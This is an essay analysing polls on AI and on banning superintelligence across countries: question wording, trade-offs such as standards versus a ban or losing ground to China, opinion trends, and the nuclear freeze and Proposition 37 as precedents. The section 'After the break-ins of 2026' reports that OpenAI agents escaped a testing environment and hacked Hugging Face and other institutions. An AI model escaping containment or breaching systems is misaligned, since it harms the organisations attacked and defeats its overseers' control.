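Chalfant (2026), in *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*, reports on a Gallup survey of 37 countries. In 34 of them, more adults expressed positive feelings about AI than negative ones. In 25, a majority of adults who were aware of AI expected it to improve their daily lives. Majorities in only 18 expected it to have a positive effect on their country, so people seem more confident that AI will benefit them personally than that it will benefit their country.

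Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* reports gloomier views in 25 countries in early 2025. Pew asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life made people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or both equally. The median share across countries was 34% for more concerned, 16% for more excited, and 42% for both equally.

Gallup and Pew surveyed different countries more than a year apart, but the mixed feelings of that largest group may explain much of the disagreement between their results. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), which covers 32 countries, also notes that the same people are often both excited and nervous. Such people can truthfully report positive feelings to one pollster and concern to another.

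Ipsos found that people in Asia and Latin America are on average more likely to think that AI has more benefits than drawbacks, while people in Europe and North America are more likely to be nervous about it. The gap is especially large between the two leading AI powers. In Ipsos's 2024 survey, 83% of Chinese respondents thought that AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. The share who see more benefits than drawbacks rose between 2022 and 2025 in many of the 30 countries that Ipsos surveyed, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

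Such surveys may make populous countries look more enthusiastic than they are. Ipsos conducted its survey for Google online, including in India and Brazil, so it couldn't reach people who are offline. Pew found that people who use the internet less often and people with less education are particularly likely to be more concerned than excited. In countries where many people have little schooling or are rarely online, an online sample therefore leaves out many of the people most likely to worry.

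Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) avoided this problem by using face-to-face interviews in several countries, including India, Indonesia and Brazil. Roughly half of Brazilians were more concerned than excited about AI, about the same share as in the United States. Brazil is only one country, but a large one, and its result doesn't fit the idea that people in the West are worried about AI while people elsewhere are hopeful.

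Gallup counted only adults who are aware of AI when it found majorities expecting AI to improve their daily lives. In a hypothetical country where 60% of adults have heard of AI and 55% of those expect it to improve their lives, the optimists are only 33% of all adults, but Gallup would still list the country among the 25. This matters for a global majority because people who have never heard of AI are also part of humanity, and they can hardly have a settled opinion on superintelligence.

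Pew's 25 countries don't include China, and Ipsos's Chinese respondents are more urban and better educated than the country as a whole. They may also hesitate to criticise a technology that their government promotes, even in an anonymous survey. Ipsos's 83% is therefore probably too high, but the error would have to be very large for Chinese opinion of AI to resemble American opinion.

Even accurate polling on AI in general would reveal little about support for a ban. In the British survey that ITIF described, people were more optimistic than not about AI, but only 21% thought creating superintelligence was a good idea. If Indians and Indonesians make the same distinction, majorities in both countries could oppose superintelligence despite enthusiasm for chatbots and medical software. A ban would leave existing tools legal, so enthusiasts would lose nothing they already use. It would be harder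 to persuade them to support a pause, which would also stop the next versions of those tools.

But the British example doesn't prove that other countries would follow. People in a poor country may hope that more powerful AI will provide the doctors and teachers they lack, and they may see a ban as a rule that rich countries thought of once they were comfortable. Surveys about daily life can't show which of the two attitudes is more common. Gallup, Pew and Ipsos have measured how people in much of the world feel about AI, but Politico has measured support for a pause in only a small part of it. Whether most people in the world would support or oppose a ban is therefore a guess.

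Interviewing 2,000 people in each of the ten most populous countries, which hold about 56% of humanity, would give a better answer. That would take 20,000 interviews, slightly fewer than Ipsos carried out for Google. The bigger worry is whether people would understand the question. Gallup tested its AI questions before including them in its 2026 World Poll, and found that many people who had heard of AI but didn't use it gave reasoned answers. One of them, from India, explained that AI tools improve when they receive more training data. Gallup wants to see how well such people understand the questions in the full poll before it draws firm conclusions. A question about superintelligence, which nobody has built, would be harder to understand than Gallup's.

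## How support changes when alternatives and costs are named

People who tell a pollster that they support a ban on superintelligence are usually comparing it with whatever they expect to happen otherwise. For many Americans, that is probably an unregulated AI industry. People might stop supporting a ban if they were offered another policy they liked better, or told of a cost they hadn't considered. Pollsters can test this by naming the alternative or the cost in the question, as several did in 2025 and 2026, mostly in the United States.

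### Standards, a ban or no regulation

The most direct comparison is in the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). The Institute, an American group that polls the public on AI policy, surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026. It mainly used forced choices, in which respondents pick one of two stated policies or say they aren't sure, and set each policy against the strongest objection to it.

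One policy was mandatory standards that would require companies to build safety measures into their most advanced models, including guardrails to stop AI from evading human control or being used to make bioweapons. Another was no regulation, under which users would be responsible for anything illegal they did with AI. The last was a ban on systems more powerful than today's.

| Choice offered | First policy | Second policy | Not sure |
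|---|---|---|---|
| Standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Standards or a ban | 66% | 21% | 13% |
| A ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |

These results fit a single ranking, with standards first, a ban second and no regulation last. Pairwise votes don't always produce a ranking, because majorities can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Here, standards beat each alternative one to one, which makes them what voting theorists call a Condorcet winner. A legislature that voted like these respondents would end up with standards whatever the order of the votes, as long as standards came to a vote.

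The totals also limit how many respondents could have ranked each option first. Only 21% prefer the ban to standards, so no more than 21% can have it as their first choice. At least 44% must put standards first, because 78% prefer standards to no regulation, 66% prefer them to a ban, and these two groups must overlap by at least 44 points (78 + 66 − 100). Of the 63% who chose the ban over no regulation, at least two thirds (42 points) did not choose it over standards. The respondents were volunteers from online panels and the margin of error is 4.2 points, but neither is likely to overturn leads of 45 points or more.

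The 63% support for the ban is close to the 68% that Data for Progress found for the Sanders-Casar bill after describing it to respondents. Much of that 68% could likewise depend on respondents not being offered a milder option.

The Institute described standards favorably, though, promising guardrails against AI evading human control. A voter who believes those guardrails will work has little reason to want a ban. Campaigners like Miotti want a ban because they think nobody knows how to build such guardrails for a superintelligence. The 66% to 21% result therefore shows that people prefer protection with the technology to protection without it. It doesn't show what they would choose if they expected the standards to fail, and a campaign for a ban would have to spend most of its effort persuading them that standards will fail.

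The same thing happened when the AI Policy Institute asked about local data centres. Offered a choice between a data centre with no AI-specific rules and no data centre at all, 57% chose to ban it and 21% to allow it. When the data centre came with guardrails on its AI systems and protections for workers, 38% chose to ban it and 47% to allow it. The two results are directly comparable because the Institute worded the ban identically both times.

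The ban on data centres kept two thirds of its support when people could choose regulation instead, while the ban on more powerful AI kept only one third. A likely reason is that guardrails on AI do nothing about a data centre's noise, land use or demand for electricity, so people who objected to those had no reason to switch.

The Institute also reports that 72% of Democrats and 76% of Republicans accept a local data centre with guardrails. But only 47% of all voters preferred such a data centre to none, so the party figures can't measure acceptance. They are consistent with another of the Institute's questions, in which regulated data centres beat unregulated ones by 73% to 6% and respondents couldn't refuse both. A fifth of the respondents weren't sure, and some of them may have wanted neither. A forced choice shows which of two policies people prefer, but many of them may not want either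 one.

### Slowing down instead of stopping

A question with a middle option produces a similar result. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a YouGov poll of 2,051 Americans, conducted from 16 to 18 September 2026, in which most wanted AI development to slow down and very few wanted it to stop completely. Most respondents also worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, so the low support for a complete stop was not due to a belief that AI is harmless.

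Politico's poll, which finished a day earlier, found 48% of Americans in favour of a pause. The two results are compatible, since a pause is temporary and Politico didn't offer respondents a slowdown as an option. Many of the 48% would probably have chosen one.

A slowdown has plenty of support. In an AP-NORC poll reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), 64% said AI is developing too fast, 27% said the pace is about right, and 8% said it is too slow. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that in February, 63% said AI was advancing too quickly and only 2% said too slowly. But people who say AI is developing too fast are not endorsing a particular policy, and standards that delayed each new model by six months might satisfy most of them.

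### A ban on the next model and a ban on superintelligence

The ban that drew less support than standards in June was much broader than a ban on superintelligence. It would have stopped every system more powerful than today's, including chatbots only slightly better than current ones. When the AI Policy Institute offered this ban as the alternative to no regulation, it described the ban as temporary, ending once research had proved such systems safe. That makes it closer to an open-ended pause than to the prohibition in the Statement on Superintelligence.

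In the same survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it, and 8% disagreed. This closely matches the first of the Statement's two conditions. Since 66% of voters preferred standards to a ban on more powerful systems, between 48% (82 + 66 − 100) and 66% held both views.

People can consistently hold both views: they would let companies build better models under binding rules but make them stop before they reach anything smarter than humans. The declaration *Say No To Reckless AI* asks for much the same combination. The two policies could even amount to the same thing. If regulators strictly applied a standard requiring developers to prove they can keep a system under control, it would forbid any superintelligence that lacked such a proof. To find out whether voters want a prohibition as well as standards, a pollster would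 have to offer them both standards alone and standards with a prohibition on superintelligence.

The 82% probably overstates support for such a prohibition. Respondents only had to agree or disagree with a statement, without an alternative to compare it with, and people tend to agree with whatever sounds cautious, which would have raised the figure. Even more respondents agreed with the other two statements about human control: 84% wanted Congress to address the risk of losing control of AI, and 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems.

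An older survey, the 2023 AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, suggests how much this tendency matters. It found that 71% of American adults supported regulation that slows AI development, but 37% opposed it when the question was worded in terms of opposition. The two shares add up to 108%, so the direction of the question alone must have shifted the result by at least eight points.

### How wording changes support for banning artificial minds

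The 82% statement is also about what companies should do, not what the government should forbid. Surveys about sentient AI suggest that this distinction makes a large difference to support.

In the 2023 AIMS survey, 69% of Americans supported a ban on sentient AI and 63% supported a ban on AI smarter than humans (Anthis, Pauketat et al., 2024, *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds*). The survey defined sentience as the capacity for positive and negative experiences, such as happiness and suffering. A year later, 825 American adults answered a survey about AI with subjective experience, meaning AI that perceives or feels things from its own point of view (Dreksler, Caviola et al., 2025, *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*). Only 31% agreed that governments should ban such AI, while 41% disagreed.

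Any AI that can be happy or suffer also has subjective experience, so both surveys covered nearly the same machines, yet support for a ban was 38 points lower in the survey by Dreksler and colleagues than in AIMS. Part of the gap may come from the answer options. Dreksler and colleagues let people choose a neutral middle answer or say that they didn't know, and 28% must have done one or the other. AIMS used a scale with no neutral middle for its questions on moral concern, and perhaps for the bans too. But even if all of those 28% had supported a ban when pushed, the total would have reached only 59%. The wording probably explains some of the rest, since "sentient robots" brings films to mind and "subjective experience" sounds academic. The year between the surveys probably doesn't explain the gap, because opposition to building such minds grew between 2021 and 2023.

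Dreksler and colleagues also found that 41% of respondents agreed that developers should never choose to build AI with subjective experience and 31% disagreed, whereas 31% supported a government ban and 41% opposed it. Each respondent saw a random half of the statements, so about 400 people answered each one, and a ten-point difference between groups of that size is unlikely to be due to chance. Some people evidently think that companies shouldn't build such AI but that the law shouldn't stop them.

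If opinion about superintelligence works the same way, support for a legal ban would be well below 82%, though it is hard to judge how far below. AIMS asked explicitly about a ban on smarter-than-human AI and found 63% support. YouGov found 60% in Britain with a similar question, so the result is at least repeatable. But AIMS also found majority support for banning sentient AI, and that majority disappeared when other researchers worded the question differently.

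### An experiment on rules in seven countries

Another problem with direct questions is that respondents can see what the pollster is interested in. A conjoint experiment makes this less obvious by asking people to choose between whole packages. A computer picks the features of each package at random, and researchers count how often people choose packages with a given feature. Because the other features are random, any difference between how often people choose packages with and without that feature must be due to the feature itself.

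Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran such an experiment in December 2025 with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Each respondent saw nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, in policing or in war. A proposal had three features:

- It aimed either to protect people's safety or to strengthen innovation.
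- Either governments or technology firms would develop it.
- It would apply either nationally or internationally.

A respondent might have to choose between a safety rule that governments write for a single country and an innovation rule that technology firms write for the whole world. Someone who wants both safety and international rules has to give up one, so their choice shows which matters more to them.

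Safety mattered most to respondents, who chose proposals aimed at safety about 12 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation (roughly 56% against 44%). Both proposals had the same aim in about 43% of the pairs, which reduces the difference. When one aimed at safety and the other at innovation, the safety proposal must have won about 60% of the time.

That is a clear preference, but much weaker than in the American survey, where 78% preferred standards and 8% preferred no regulation. Some of the weakness is noise, since 39% of respondents failed a demanding attention check, though the results were only slightly stronger among those who passed. A better explanation is that people want innovation, whereas no regulation sounds like negligence, so a large minority chooses innovation over safety.

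The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States. It was weaker in Brazil and South Africa, modest in India, and too small in China to rule out chance. Yet Chinese respondents agreed most strongly that AI needs regulation, averaging 5.6 on a seven-point scale. They seem to want regulation without especially wanting it to put safety before innovation. The results from India and China are a bad sign for a global majority because both countries are so populous. They aren't conclusive, because Lundgren and Tallberg tested neither a ban nor superintelligence, and people can want innovation in factories and policing without wanting superintelligence.

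The preference for safety was also 8.5 points smaller among people with high incomes, advanced education and professional or managerial jobs than among people with none of these advantages. Legislators and their advisers mostly belong to the first group, so a government might be less keen on a ban than its voters, even without lobbying.

### Losing the lead to China

When polled, most Americans choose caution on AI even after hearing the usual objection to restricting it in the United States, which is that China would then win the race.

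In a December 2025 Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters, eight in ten favoured a careful approach to managing the risks of AI, and two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). The sample came from a national voter file instead of an online panel, which makes the result more trustworthy than most. But respondents don't seem to have had to accept a loss, because they could choose caution and still hope that America would stay ahead.

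Gallup at least named a drawback of caution when it surveyed American adults with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with keeping the United States ahead in technology. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 80% wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly as a result. Only 9% wanted to develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant reducing the rules. Among Republicans, 79% favoured keeping the rules. The sponsor had no obvious interest in this result, but the question was about keeping rules rather than adding them, so people who oppose every new restriction on AI could still have chosen the popular answer.

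The polling firm Change Research posed the hardest version of the trade-off in an April 2026 survey of 2,702 registered voters. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that a majority preferred stricter rules even if they potentially ceded America's lead to China. More Republicans wanted regulation than opposed it on those terms. In March 2025, the firm had already found a majority for stricter rules at the expense of American companies' competitiveness. The word "potentially" softens the loss in the 2026 question, but the question names the country that would gain.

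Support for mandatory standards therefore seems to hold up fairly well when people hear the objection about China, but none of the three polls shows that support for a ban would. Their respondents accepted a risk of falling behind in exchange for careful development, rules for safety and data security, or stricter regulation, all of which let American companies keep competing. A ban that applied only to the United States would stop those companies from competing at some point, and it has much less support than standards even before anyone mentions China.

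### Costs at home

Pollsters usually describe the domestic downside of restricting AI vaguely, such as "slower innovation" in the AI Policy Institute's questions or "more slowly" in Gallup's. Few people can say how slower innovation would affect them. They might answer differently if pollsters told them that a treatment for a common cancer would arrive ten years later, or that wages would grow half as much. These examples are invented, but opponents of a ban would certainly make similar claims in a campaign.

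People may not see the economic effects as a cost. Most respondents in the AP-NORC poll thought it highly important for the government to grow the economy, but even more, about eight in ten, said the same about protecting workers. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Los Angeles Times that his main worry is losing his job to self-driving trucks, so slower progress would benefit him. But a ban on superintelligence might disappoint him, because it would still allow self-driving trucks that aren't superintelligent.

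### Wanting to lead and wanting to slow down

Many Americans want AI to be developed cautiously and also want the United States to lead. In Gallup's survey, 80% wanted rules that slow development and 79% considered it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, so at least 59% held both views (80 + 79 − 100). Similarly, in the CBS News poll, most people wanted AI to slow down, and most also wanted the United States to develop it faster than China.

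One explanation is that many people want the lead only mildly. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults, in which 43% said it was extremely or very important that the United States lead the world in AI, 34% said it was somewhat important, and 22% said it was not too important or not important at all. The first two groups total 77%, close to Gallup's 79%, so Gallup's figure probably includes many people who wouldn't much mind giving up the lead. AP-NORC similarly found that slightly fewer than half of adults considered competing with China highly important, while eight in ten considered human control of AI highly important.

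The people who care most about leading in AI may also be different from those who want to slow down. In Pew's two surveys, 43% cared strongly about the lead and 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly, so as few as 6% could hold both views. Republicans are more likely than Democrats to care strongly about leading (54% compared with 34%), while Democrats are more likely to say AI is developing too fast (three quarters compared with about half of Republicans, according to AP-NORC). Some of the apparent contradiction in public opinion is therefore disagreement between different people.

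For everyone else, the two wishes can be consistent, because a country can slow down and keep its lead if its rivals slow down too. Suppose American companies release a new generation of models every six months and Chinese companies are one generation behind. If both halve their pace, each generation takes a year, but the Americans are still one generation ahead. People would have to choose between safety and the lead only if one side slowed down alone.

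A mutual slowdown would satisfy people who want both caution and an American lead, but a mutual ban would eventually end that lead. American companies would stop at the most powerful system the law allowed, and Chinese companies would reach the same limit one generation later. Neither side would then be ahead, except perhaps in how many chips it had or how well it used its models. Polls that show support for slowing down may therefore overstate support for a ban among people who care about staying ahead.

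For anyone who believes that China is ahead in AI, a ceiling would let the United States catch up. In the Pew Research Center survey, 36% of Americans thought China was more advanced in AI and only 12% thought the United States was. Public First had found that just over half of Americans put their own country first. Pew let people answer that the two were about equal or that they weren't sure, and 51% did, but that doesn't explain why three times as many chose China as chose the United States. If many Americans don't know who is leading, either side of a campaign could probably change their view of what the country would give up under a ban.

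### A ban that binds rivals too

The available surveys provide only limited evidence on whether a treaty that also bound China would have much more support than a ban in the United States alone.

Americans tend to support international cooperation on AI, but not overwhelmingly. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 55% supported coordinating standards with allies and 26% opposed it, which was weaker support than most of the domestic rules in the survey received. When Gallup asked how the country should advance its AI technology, 42% preferred to work with a broad group of allies and friendly countries, 19% with a few of the closest allies, and 14% alone. Both questions were about cooperating with allies rather than with the countries that Americans worry about losing to.

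In the seven-country experiment, applying a rule internationally made people choose it only about three points more often. Respondents in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain preferred international rules. Americans had no clear preference, and Chinese respondents preferred national ones, strongly so for AI in warfare. International rules therefore appealed least in the two countries that matter most to a treaty. Lundgren and Tallberg note that opinion on trade and the environment also tends to follow a country's competitive position. But American and Chinese respondents could not tell from the phrase "at the international level" that the other country would have to stop.

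An experiment could separate these effects. Researchers would ask one random group of Americans about a ban on superintelligence in the United States alone, a second about the same ban applied to China too, and a third about a ban on both countries with inspectors in each. With 1,000 people in each group, chance would rarely produce a difference of more than about four and a half percentage points between two groups. If the second group were no more favourable than the first, fear of China would not be what holds support down. If only the third group were more favourable, people would be more worried about China cheating than about it refusing to sign. The same experiment in China, with the countries reversed, would be at least as informative.

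## Whether majorities hold as the technology gets nearer

Poll respondents have so far judged machines that nobody has built, and they may judge differently as those machines get closer to existing. De Garis expects opposition to harden as machines become visibly smarter. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute expects fear to fade as people use AI. Either could be right, since a new ability or an accident can make the danger easier to picture, but people also grow attached to tools that save them time, and some will earn a living from them.

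Chilson's prediction is more likely to hold because useful products arrive years before a superintelligence could cause the worst harm. Support for a ban therefore has to last while people are already benefiting from the technology.

Questions that a pollster repeats in the same words are the best test of whether majorities hold, because a change in wording can't explain a change in the answers. The repeated questions below cover AI's effects, government regulation and data centres, not a ban on superintelligence. The answers can show whether the concern behind a ban is growing or fading, but not how many people want one.

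### The same questions, months or years apart

Americans became gloomier about AI between 2025 and early 2026. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. That 11-point rise is well outside the margin of error for the difference, which is about 4.7 points if April's poll had a margin similar to March's 3.3. Balara reports a similar trend among registered voters, with the share who were extremely or very worried about AI rising seven points in two years, to 63% in December 2025.

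For a while, though, Chilson's prediction looked right. *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports a yearly survey by Gallup and Bentley University. The share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. Among adults under 30, it rose from 27% in 2024 to 47% in 2026. Gallup gives no margins of error, but if each survey had at least 1,000 respondents, the national rise of eight points is too large to be chance.

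The general mood hardly changed during 2026. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares two surveys of about 1,300 American adults each, the first from 17 February to 20 March and the second from 16 June to 19 July. According to 최's article for the South Korean news agency Newspim, *미국인 81% "혁신보다 AI 안전 우선"…트럼프 '자율 규제'와 온도 차*, Quinnipiac repeated some of its March questions in a survey of 1,202 adults between 24 and 27 September, with a margin of error of 3.5 points.

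| View | Pollster | Earlier | Later | Change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life | Quinnipiac University Poll | 55% (March) | 53% (September) | −2 ± 4.8 |
| AI's impact on the US will be negative | Annenberg Public Policy Center | 41.9% (February–March) | 39.5% (June–July) | −2.4 ± 4.8 |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg Public Policy Center | 65.4% (February–March) | 67.9% (June–July) | +2.5 ± 4.7 |
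| Oppose new data centres in their area | Annenberg Public Policy Center | 48.9% (February–March) | 60.6% (June–July) | +11.8 ± 4.9 |
| Oppose a data centre in their community | 최 | 65% (March) | 72% (September) | +7 ± 4.8 |

Only opposition to data centres clearly grew. The larger of the two increases was between the two Annenberg surveys. Opposition rose by 12.5 points among the 1,241 people who answered both, so a different mix of respondents doesn't explain the increase.

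This is a kind of hardening, but it has little to do with superintelligence. In March, Quinnipiac gave opponents of a local data centre three possible reasons for their opposition, and 72% chose electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise. People turned against something they could see and might have to pay for. A campaign for a ban could recruit them, but it would have to give them a reason to care about the AI being trained in the data centres.

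Attitudes outside the United States show less sign of moving in either direction. Ipsos (2026), which has run its survey for five years, found that they had shifted little since a sudden change between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT appeared. This fits poorly with both predictions, since AI systems improved greatly over the next three years.

Public First's 15-country poll in June 2026 found that the United States and Canada had the most negative balance of opinion on whether AI would make society better, while Nigeria had the most positive, followed by Vietnam, India and Brazil (GZERO Media, 2026). A single poll can't show a trend, but this one suggests that if opinion hardened against AI, North Americans would become firmer in a view many already hold, while Nigerians and Indians would have to change their minds. GZERO Media links the pessimism in rich countries to fears for office and entry-level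 jobs, which could spread as AI does. It links the optimism elsewhere to hopes for growth and opportunity, so that optimism might last as long as people still expect those benefits.

### Users and non-users

If familiarity removes fear, people who use AI often should be less worried than people who never do. They are, but they want regulation almost as much. The Annenberg Public Policy Center divided its summer respondents by how often they had used AI in the past month:

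| View | Non-users | Light users | Heavy users |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's impact on the US will be negative | 54% | 40% | 29% |
| AI's impact on the US will be positive | 9% | 14% | 29% |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 71% | 70% | 63% |
| Oppose new data centres in their area | 64% | 60% | 60% |

Heavy users are those who had used AI "many times" or almost every day. The groups are small, so the gaps between non-users and heavy users have a margin of error of nine or ten points. The 25-point gap in the first row is far outside that margin, but the eight-point gap on regulation could be due to chance.

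If every American became a heavy user and adopted the views of today's heavy users, the share expecting a negative impact would fall from 39% to 29%, but 63% would still say the government had done too little. Heavier use alone would therefore leave a majority in favor of tighter rules. Support for a ban, which is lower to begin with, might weaken more, but the survey didn't ask about one.

Even this calculation probably exaggerates the effect of habit. It assumes that using AI makes people like it, but some people must avoid AI because they already dislike it. Tracking members of the Annenberg panel who began using AI between one survey and the next could help to separate the two explanations.

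Changes over time suggest that using AI has a small effect on opinion, at least compared with other influences. In the Quinnipiac polls, the share of Americans who said they had never used AI tools fell from 33% in April 2025 to 27% in March 2026. If pessimism among these new users had fallen by 25 points, the full gap between non-users and heavy users, national pessimism would have fallen by 1.5 points (6% of 25), but it rose by 11 points. *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew Research Center report (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), also found more Americans using chatbots while views of AI leaned negative, even among younger adults.

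AI use doesn't always grow. Between the two Annenberg surveys, the share who had not used AI in the past month rose from 16% to 21%, and the share who used it almost every day fell from 22% to 16%. School and office holidays may explain the drop, but it still suggests that many people aren't attached to AI yet.

Comparisons between countries, like those between users and non-users, don't show whether using AI eases people's doubts about it. Social Europe reports that 65% of Spaniards use a chatbot every week, compared with 47% of Americans and 37% of Britons, who are gloomier about AI than continental Europeans. Using AI may have reassured the Spaniards, or they may have had fewer doubts to begin with.

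Worries about jobs are so far turning Americans against AI, although jobs were expected to give people a reason to support it. In Quinnipiac polls, the share who expect AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026. CBS News found that people who expect AI to take jobs are also more pessimistic about it in other ways, although more workers expect AI to make their own work easier than harder. Opposition could weaken if whole industries came to depend on AI, because their employees would then lose something from a ban on better systems.

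People are more likely to become attached to AI through medicine. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked about AI's expected impact in 13 areas, and medical research was the only one in which more people expected good than harm, by 57% to 16%. Among heavy users, the split was 72% to 10%. A company that wanted to turn voters against a ban would presumably talk about cancer research rather than chatbots. Supporters of a ban could answer that existing kinds of AI can do much of that research, but they would be arguing against a hope that most people already have.

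### After the break-ins of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke out of a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026) describes this as one of several incidents in which agents from major firms breached the websites of companies, research institutions and government agencies. If actual incidents like these harden public opinion, the effect should first appear in the autumn polls.

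Polls taken before and after the break-ins show little sign of a surge in pessimism about AI. The share of Americans who expect AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives was 55% in March and 53% in September. Allowing for the margin of error, the change could be anywhere from a seven-point fall to a three-point rise, so a large surge is very unlikely. The share who think AI is moving too fast was also almost the same in a Pew poll in February (63%) and an AP-NORC poll in late September (64%), though this comparison is rougher because the pollsters differ.

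Opposition to data centres rose between March and September, but most of the rise probably came before the break-ins. The second Annenberg survey, which found opposition up by about 12 points, ended on 19 July. According to OpenAI's incident report, the company discovered the next day that its agents were probably responsible for the break-ins.

The break-ins may have changed people's opinions about AI. *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, an October article by The Pulse of NH, reports an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll in which 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, compared with 65% for mass job losses and 33% for human extinction. People evidently find hacking the most believable of these dangers, and it had just been in the news. But Americans have worried about hackers for decades, and without answers to the same question from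 June, it's impossible to know how much of the 73% was new.

Even a clear rise would not have proved that the break-ins caused it, because too much else happened at the same time. As The Blaze notes, the warnings from Anthropic employees that preceded Politico's September poll also prompted the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to publish an essay in favour of slowing down. OpenAI then cancelled a model over safety concerns, and data centres were an issue in the election campaign under way. Someone who became more worried in September could have been reacting to any of these events, or to a neighbour losing a job.

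Comparing results from different pollsters doesn't help, because their questions differ too much. About a week after CBS News found very little support for a complete stop, 30% of Quinnipiac's respondents wanted to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, according to El Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*. Another 47% wanted to slow down for the same purpose, 14% preferred the current pace and 5% a faster one. Support for stopping may not have grown that week, since Quinnipiac asked about a stop that would end once safety could be evaluated.

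A survey that happens to be under way when news breaks gives better evidence. Researchers can compare people interviewed in the days before with similar people interviewed in the days after, when little else is likely to have changed. Repeating a question about control of AI, or about a ban, would also be more informative than repeating one about daily life, because a person can be appalled that AI agents broke into a company and still find that AI makes their own life easier.

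### The nuclear freeze

Earlier campaigns can show what happens to a majority over years, which polls from a few months of 2026 can't. The closest parallel to a ban on superintelligence is the American campaign for a nuclear freeze, which asked the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Like many proposals on AI, the freeze was to be mutual and verifiable.

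In 1982, ten states and dozens of cities and counties voted on a nuclear freeze, though none of the votes bound the federal government. The freeze passed in every state but Arizona and won about 60% of all votes cast. The margin was only 52% to 48% in California, where voters heard the Reagan administration's full case against it.

Most Americans continued to support a nuclear freeze, but they didn't get one. The House of Representatives rejected a freeze resolution by two votes in August 1982, then passed a weakened one by 278 to 149 in May 1983. The Senate set it aside that October by 58 to 40. New American missiles began arriving in West Germany the next month. In 1984 Ronald Reagan, who opposed the freeze, carried 49 of the 50 states against Walter Mondale, who supported it. Many people who wanted a freeze must have voted for Reagan because they cared more about something else.

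Three years later, Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty to eliminate a whole class of missiles. Historians disagree about how much credit the movement deserves. The treaty came five years after the referendums, and supporters of a ban on superintelligence may not have that long.

The freeze also resembles such a ban in that nobody could try out a nuclear war to see whether it was safe. That may partly explain why familiarity didn't end the opposition. But nuclear weapons had already destroyed two cities, so nobody had to take the danger on trust. Voters also had nothing to buy or use, whereas AI companies have hundreds of millions of customers.

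### Labels on genetically engineered food

Supporters of a superintelligence ban should worry most about the precedent of California's Proposition 37, which would have required labels on genetically engineered food. In September 2012, a University of Southern California poll found 61% of voters in favour and 25% against. By late October, after weeks of advertising by opponents, support had fallen to 44% and opposition had risen to 42%. On 6 November the measure lost by 51.4% to 48.6%. Monsanto, other seed companies and food manufacturers had spent about $46 million against it, while supporters had spent about $9 million.

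The undecided share was 14% in both September and October, so undecided voters didn't cause that collapse. Supporters lost 17 points and opponents gained 17. Many people must have switched sides within a few weeks, or become undecided while previously undecided voters decided to vote no. The advertisements told voters that labels would raise their grocery bills and that the measure was full of odd exemptions, and mostly didn't discuss the safety of the food.

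If support fell by 17 points, the share backing the Sanders-Casar bill would drop from 68% to 51%, and the share preferring a ban on more powerful AI over no regulation would drop from 63% to 46%.

Support for a ban could fall in the same way, but those figures don't predict that it will. Campaign strategists remember Proposition 37 because opinion reversed so sharply, so it may not be typical, and the side that spends more doesn't always win. California's insurers spent more than $60 million on the 1988 election trying to defeat Proposition 103, which cut insurance rates, and it still narrowly passed. Perhaps it helped that drivers knew what they were paying for insurance, while few shoppers had thought much about engineered maize.

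Superintelligence is more like the maize in that respect, since few voters have firm views on it. But by 2012 Americans had been eating genetically engineered food for well over a decade without apparent harm, and opponents of the labels could cite that record. Superintelligence has no such record. Proposition 37 also would have required a label rather than a ban, so its supporters had less at stake than people who believe they are voting on their survival.

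### The first birth by in vitro fertilisation

Opinion on in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body, changed in the way Chilson expects opinion on AI to change. In 1969 a Harris poll found that most Americans thought making "test-tube babies" was against God's will. Prominent scientists and ethicists warned of deformed children and of a slide towards manufactured human beings. Louise Brown, the first child conceived by IVF, was born healthy in England on 25 July 1978. In a Gallup poll the next month, about 60% of Americans favoured the procedure and fewer than 30% opposed it.

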